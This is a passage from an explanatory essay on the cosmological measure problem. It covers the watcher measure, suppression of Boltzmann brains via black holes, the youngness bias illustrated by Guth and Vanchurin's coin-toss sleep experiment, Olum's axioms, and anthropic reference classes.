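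Raphael Bousso found an exception. Suppose that the lowest-energy dS vacuum cannot support observers or Boltzmann brains, and that its only possible transition is up to a certain high-energy vacuum. From there the watcher moves to a habitable vacuum, where inflation and ordinary evolution follow. The upward jump may take an enormous time, but with no alternative it is certain to happen, so every history includes ordinary observers. But if the lowest vacuum can also decay to an AdS vacuum, it will almost always do that first, and Boltzmann brains are likely to dominate again.

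Nobody has yet calculated the real distribution. In the model of Garriga and colleagues, where the field lands depends on its speed and the layout of the valleys. The model doesn't link the landing place directly to entropy, so it seems closest to the neutral case. Strumia and Teresi suggest that a bounce near the Planck density might populate all vacua of lower energy. They also consider a milder bounce, which would lead only to vacua slightly above the AdS vacuum that collapsed.

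### Escape through black holes

If AdS crunches bounce, the singularities inside black holes may bounce too. A worldline that falls into a black hole would then emerge in another vacuum, so the watcher could leave its vacuum before it meets any Boltzmann brains.

Black holes can form in empty dS space by random fluctuation, just as brains can. For an object of mass M, the rate is roughly proportional to

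exp(−M/T),

where T = H/2π is the temperature of the vacuum. The lightest objects are therefore by far the most common. The lightest black hole that physicists can meaningfully discuss has about the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10^-5 grams. A human brain of 1.4 kilograms is about 6 × 10^7 times heavier, so its exponent is larger by the same factor.

Garriga and Vilenkin estimate that in our vacuum the watcher would wait about exp(10^62) to meet a Planck-mass black hole and about exp(6 × 10^69) to meet a 1.4 kg brain. (The unit of time makes no practical difference to numbers this large.) A brain is easier to hit because its volume is more than 10^100 times larger, but that factor is negligible compared with the difference in waiting times. The watcher therefore almost certainly leaves our vacuum before a brain appears. Ordinary observers need only billions of years to evolve, so the watcher has ample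 time to meet them.

The drawback is that the measure then depends on unknown physics at the Planck scale. The lifetime of every dS vacuum depends on the mass of the lightest possible black hole, and the next vacuum depends on what happens inside that black hole. If the lightest possible black hole had twice the Planck mass, the wait would be exp(2 × 10^62), the square of the original figure. Without black holes, only the bounces depend on the Planck scale, and one can calculate how dS vacua decay using physics at lower energies.

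Garriga and Vilenkin discuss three ways to treat black holes:

- **Exclude the transitions.** When the black hole evaporates, the worldline continues from that point in the original space. But a dS bubble that forms inside a Minkowski bubble eventually lies inside a black hole, so this rule would block the watcher's escape from Minkowski bubbles. It is also unclear when a worldline in such a bubble should return to the original space.
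- **Leave the question to quantum gravity.** Tiny black holes barely affect the cosmic horizon, so they may be brief fluctuations that have nothing to do with transitions between vacua. In that case the watcher's worldline might itself be only an approximate concept.
- **Allow the transitions.** Most of them then go through black holes of about the Planck mass.

Only the third option suppresses Boltzmann brains. In the other two, small black holes have no effect on the measure.

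### The same suppression without bounces

The black-hole argument also works for at least one other measure, the scale-factor cutoff. Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021) applied it to that measure in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, without assuming that singularities bounce.

Each worldline in this measure represents an equal volume of space at the cutoff. Black holes swallow some worldlines, which reduces the volume of old, empty space where Boltzmann brains form. Most ordinary observers live in regions that formed shortly before the cutoff, so the losses barely reduce their number. In each vacuum, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is roughly the rate at which brains form divided by the rate at which the vacuum decays. Olum and colleagues argue that the decay rate should include the rate at which black holes form, which is much higher than the rate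 for brains. In our vacuum, space would expand by a factor of about exp(exp(10^60)) before the losses to black holes had much effect, but the measure takes the limit of infinite expansion, so the delay doesn't matter.

The argument requires the lightest Boltzmann brain to weigh more than the Planck mass. This holds for a human brain and for every computer anyone has built. But if the only limit on a computer's mass is the number of bits it has to store, a lighter device might be able to simulate human thought. The same condition applies to the watcher measure, provided such devices count as observers. The formation rate of small black holes is also somewhat controversial, because some physicists reject the geometry used in one calculation, which has a sharp point. Olum and colleagues reply that calculations for charged black holes avoid the sharp point and give the same rate when the mass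 is small.

They also describe a way to reach high-energy vacua without a crunch. A fluctuation could create a small region of high-energy vacuum that looks like a black hole from outside but inflates inside. The most likely result is the vacuum with the highest energy, because it needs the smallest region and therefore the least mass. Like a bounce, this process violates detailed balance and gives the multiverse new low-entropy starting points. Its rate is uncertain, and Olum and colleagues call their own formula for it a plausible guess.

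## Does the measure avoid the youngness problem, and what does it imply for anthropic reasoning?

The watcher measure retains a mild youngness bias, which Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge and don't know how to remove. The bias is too small to conflict with any observation, but it has the odd consequence that a person's probabilities can change during sleep even though the person learns nothing new.

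### How large the bias is

The bias toward young universes is stronger when the growth time is shorter. The growth time is how long the multiverse takes to increase in volume by a factor of about 2.7.

Under the proper-time cutoff, the fastest-inflating vacuum sets the growth time. Guth and Vanchurin put this time at about 10^-38 second if that vacuum inflates at the very high energies described by grand unified theories. The cutoff therefore favors young universes, which are hotter than old ones, so observers should expect a hot sky. The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the big bang, has a measured temperature of about 2.7 K, but Guth and Vanchurin cite Max Tegmark's estimate that the probability of finding it below 3 K would be 10^(-10^56) under this cutoff.

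Under the scale-factor cutoff, the growth time is comparable to the expansion time of our universe, about 14 billion years. Guth and Vanchurin consider the resulting bias undetectable. The watcher measure has the same kind of mild bias.

### Where to count a long story

The bias in the watcher measure comes from how it treats stories that last at least as long as the expansion time. One such story starts with a small region at the beginning of inflation inside a new bubble and ends billions of years later, when astronomers measure Q, the size of the initial density variations from which galaxies grew. Expansion tends to carry the watcher away from the place where the story ends, so its worldline may cross the beginning and miss the measurement. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore had to decide which part of the story the watcher must cross for it to count.

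Counting at the beginning leads to a problem called the Q-catastrophe. If inflation stretches lengths by a factor of e^N, each starting region grows in volume by e^(3N) and produces that many times more measurements. A region with N = 70 would produce e^30 (about 10^13) times as many measurements as one with N = 60. In many models Q depends on N, so this weighting would strongly favor values of Q at which observers can barely exist, and typical observers would find a much harsher environment than ours.

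Counting each story at its final stage avoids this problem. Inflation still multiplies the number of measurements by e^(3N), but it also increases the volume they occupy by the same factor, so the watcher encounters no more of them. The final stage can include records of earlier events, so different long stories can still be distinguished. Garriga and Vilenkin call counting at the end the best available option. Its drawback is that expansion also dilutes any outcome that takes longer to occur.

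### A coin toss and two sleepers

Guth and Vanchurin show the effect with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two subjects, Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, will sleep for a minute and which for an hour. Neither learns the result. In the 59 minutes between the two wakings, the volume of the multiverse grows by a factor Z. When Rosencrantz wakes, how likely is it that he slept for only a minute?

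The coin suggests 1/2, but a global time cutoff gives a different answer. The short sleepers who wake before the cutoff come from all experiments that began at least a minute before it. The long sleepers come only from those that began at least an hour before it. The number of experiments grows with the volume, so there are Z short wakings for every long one, and

P(short) = Z / (Z + 1).

If Z is 4, the probability is 4/5. If Rosencrantz then goes back to sleep without learning the answer and wakes again just over an hour after the toss, the probability returns to 1/2, because both kinds of sleeper wake for the second time equally long after the toss.

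The watcher measure gives the same result without a cutoff surface, because a bedroom keeps its size while the space around it expands. Suppose a region contains 1,000 short sleepers and 1,000 long ones. Between the short sleepers' waking and the long sleepers' waking, the region grows by a factor Z. The density of bedrooms falls by the same factor, so the watcher is Z times less likely to pass through a long sleeper's bedroom at waking than a short sleeper's. Correcting for cross-section doesn't remove this factor, because both wakings take up the same volume. Following the worldline for longer doesn't remove it either, because the same dilution happens on every visit.

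At roughly today's expansion rate, distances double in ten billion years and volumes grow eightfold. If expansion carries the subjects apart at this rate and their sleeps differ by 59 minutes, Z exceeds 1 by about 2.3 × 10^-14, which raises the probability above 1/2 by about 6 × 10^-15. If the sleeps differed by ten billion years, Z would be 8 and the probability would be 8/9.

The shift may be even smaller for sleepers on Earth. Garriga and Vilenkin note that the watcher moves like a particle of cold dark matter, the invisible matter that gathers in and around galaxies. Gravity stops a galaxy from expanding, so the bedrooms inside it do not thin out around a watcher bound to the same galaxy. Garriga and Vilenkin do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their explanation of the bias.

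Guth and Vanchurin's experiment resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a subject wakes once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether the outcome with more wakings deserves more weight. But in Guth and Vanchurin's experiment each subject wakes exactly once, and every toss produces one short sleep and one long one. Even someone who gives every waking equal weight has no obvious reason to assign the short sleep a probability other than 1/2.

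### Does time end, or does delay bias the count?

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, treat the cutoff as a real end of time. On this view, Rosencrantz can't be sure that he will wake at all. If he does wake, he learns that time has not ended yet, which is more likely after a minute than after an hour, so he changes his probability from 1/2 as he would with any other evidence.

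Bousso and colleagues argue that an infinite collection of events has no definite proportions, so a cutoff defines the collection rather than sampling from a larger one that has definite proportions. Moving the cutoff later doesn't change the share of lives it interrupts. Under the scale-factor cutoff, they calculate a 50% chance that time will end within the next 3.3 billion years.

The watcher measure doesn't fit this reading well, although Garriga and Vilenkin do not discuss the point. The watcher's worldline passes through a laboratory and continues, and spacetime extends beyond it on all sides. There is no counted region whose edge could be the end of the world.

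Guth and Vanchurin reply that the probabilities can be consistent even if time never ends. However large N is, half of the whole numbers up to N cannot be doubled without exceeding N, but this does not mean that the whole numbers end. They explain the sleep experiment by the order of counting. Suppose each experiment produces a "short" report and a "long" report at the same moment, and each subject posts one on waking. The two kinds alternate if they are counted in the order they were written, but there may be two short reports for every long one if they are counted in the order they were posted, even though no report is lost. They call this time-delay bias.

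They check the idea with bets. Suppose Z is 4, and Rosencrantz agrees to pay the experimenter $1 on waking if he slept for a minute, while she pays him $4 if he slept for an hour. Using the cutoff's probabilities, he breaks even on average. The experimenter, who has been awake throughout, still gives each outcome a probability of 1/2, so the bet looks bad for her. But she would receive her $1 59 minutes earlier than she would have to pay $4, so she breaks even if $1 in the bank grows to $4 in that time. The two views agree when the interest rate equals the expansion rate of the multiverse.

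The bias also doesn't let anyone influence the world. Someone could arrange to sleep for a minute if an experiment finds one mass for the Higgs particle and for an hour if it finds another. On waking, they should favour the first mass by Z to 1. But once the clock shows that more than an hour has passed, the two masses are equally likely again. The bias affects only people who are unsure what time it is. Guth and Vanchurin claim that such measures are consistent, but they don't claim that any of them is correct.

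### Olum's axioms

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, rejects both responses. He agrees that an end of time would remove the paradox, but sees no reason to turn a device for handling infinities into a physical boundary. He also finds it unacceptable for probabilities to change merely because time passes. He proposes two axioms:

1. If an observer receives no new information between two times, and every worldline that includes either time includes both, the observer's probabilities should stay the same.
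2. If indistinguishable observers are together, they should agree on the chance of events that they can all observe.

The condition about worldlines in axiom 1 allows for death and duplication. A patient who wakes after dangerous surgery has learned something, and someone who knew that a coin toss would determine whether they were copied may have learned something too.

Olum then describes a universe in which no measure can satisfy both axioms. Every hour, forever, a machine creates three observers in a shared apartment. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. The three can talk, and they know that exactly one card is blue. By axiom 2, each must assign a probability of 1/3 to their own card being blue.

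The machine then closes the doors and rearranges the rooms into pairs, each with one blue and one red observer. There are enough blue observers because the supply is endless. The two red observers from hour 1 join the blue ones from hours 1 and 2, the two from hour 2 join the blue ones from hours 3 and 4, and so on. Time runs more slowly in some rooms, so everyone's clock shows 12:30 when the doors reopen. Everyone knew the plan from the start, so nobody has learned anything, and by axiom 1 the probability of having a blue card remains 1/3. But each pair knows that exactly one of its two cards is blue, so by axiom 2 the probability must be 1/2.

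The proof covers every possible measure, including the watcher measure. The sleep experiment shows that the watcher measure violates axiom 1, as Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge. It probably satisfies axiom 2, though Olum does not check this. After the correction for cross-section, a random worldline is equally likely to meet either member of a pair, so each should assign probability 1/2.

To show why axiom 1 matters, Olum imagines a person in a multiverse built to produce large shifts. At noon they are 99% sure that their front door is unlocked and their back door is locked. They know that ten seconds later they will be 99% sure of the reverse, although nobody will touch the locks. If a tiger appears one second after noon and each door is a ten-second run away, Olum thinks neither door makes sense as a choice. The objection raises doubts about whether the watcher measure's numbers can guide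 belief and action as probabilities should. It does not put the measure in conflict with observation, because at today's expansion rate no one would ever face such a choice.

Measures that treat each bubble as a whole do satisfy both axioms in some realistic models, because they never place a cutoff in the middle of an observer's life. But Olum finds that they bring back the Q-catastrophe, let Boltzmann brains dominate, and fail once bubbles collide. Garriga and Vilenkin faced a similar trade-off with long stories.

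### Typical among whom?

To use any measure, we must also infer our probability of making an observation from its frequency. This inference is a matter for anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist as observers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from their reference class, the set of observers they might be. The self-indication assumption adds that an observer's existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers.

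One of Bostrom's examples shows the difference self-indication makes. A machine creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates 99 more observers in other cells. Under self-sampling alone, an observer who doesn't know their cell number gives heads a probability of 1/2. On learning that they are in cell 1, they lower it to 1/101, because being in cell 1 was certain given tails but had a 1% chance given heads. With self-indication, the probability starts at 100/101 and falls to 1/2 when they learn they are in cell 1.

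Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, defend a precise version of self-sampling and reject the extra weight for large populations. They argue that if the universe is finite, that weight would make us confident that life evolves easily before we had looked for any. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, instead weight each possible universe that a single theory allows by how many observers it contains in exactly the same subjective state as the person making the prediction. In Bostrom's example, this weighting also gives heads a probability of 100/101 at first.

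The choice of reference class can change the answer too. Azhar and colleagues recount an example from an earlier paper by Garriga and Vilenkin, in which half of all civilisations are large, half are small, and each has exactly one astronomer. An astronomer should assign a probability of 1/2 to living in a large civilisation, but an ordinary citizen should assign a higher one, because most citizens live in large ones. Both are right, given what they know about themselves. Garriga and Vilenkin concluded that the ideal reference class contains only observers with identical information, and Azhar and colleagues agree.

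### What the measure supplies

In a finite universe, self-sampling means giving every member of the reference class the same probability. As Olum points out, this is impossible for an infinite class, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The watcher measure replaces equal probabilities with shares of the watcher's encounters. To predict the next experiment, for example, one takes the watcher's corrected encounters with stories that match everything one knows, and finds the fraction in which the experiment has a given result.

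These shares do not depend on the total number of observers. If the watcher visits two vacua equally often, and civilisations last equally long in both but are 1,000 times denser in the first, then the first gets 1,000 times the weight of the second. But if extra inflation made the inhabited regions of the second a trillion times larger at the same density, its weight would not change.

The measure does not define what counts as an observer. Dorr and Arntzenius show that this does no harm when we only want to know how new evidence should change our beliefs, because our old evidence already determines the relevant group. The definition does matter when we test a theory against evidence we already have. Everyone with exactly our information has measured the same cosmological constant, so testing how well a theory predicts that value requires a wider class of observers.

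Even the narrow class may include things we would not want to count as observers. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, assume that a faithful computer simulation of a person counts as an observer. They find no clear criterion for excluding a second computer that only copies each state of the computer running the simulation, or a magnetic tape that stores the states. If one simulation has 99 such copies and another has none, it is unclear whether the odds of being the first rather than the second are 1 to 1 or 100 to 1. The watcher measure has the same problem, because using it requires deciding which objects to count.

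The measure also does not settle how to compare theories with different landscapes. With self-sampling, one can work out how probable our data are under each theory and update in the usual way. If 10% of the observers that the watcher meets in one landscape have data like ours, against 1% in another, the data favour the first by ten to one. Self-indication would also weight each theory by its number of observers, which is infinite in both. One could use the watcher's rate of meeting observers instead, but the comparison might then depend on whether the rate is per visit or per unit of time, and on which clock measures the time. Garriga and Vilenkin do not address this.

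Some philosophers doubt the starting assumption that one should be indifferent between observers one cannot tell apart. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that rationality does not require this indifference, and that some reasoning about multiverses may fail without it. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, consider replacing indifference with a bias, which could ease the worry that we are Boltzmann brains. They find that bias creates its own puzzles, including one about reflection, the principle that one's present beliefs should match the beliefs one expects to hold later. The sleep experiment raises a similar puzzle for the watcher measure, because Rosencrantz knows before he falls asleep that he will assign a different probability when he wakes.

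Dorr and Arntzenius treat a measure as part of a person's prior beliefs about their place in the world, and do not think cosmologists need to find a single correct one. They recommend averaging several measures, with more weight on simpler ones. A measure that makes our observations extremely improbable, as the proper-time cutoff does, loses nearly all its influence once one takes the evidence into account. They conclude that the measure problem is no reason to reject eternal inflation. They don't discuss the watcher measure, but on their view it could be one of the measures in the average.
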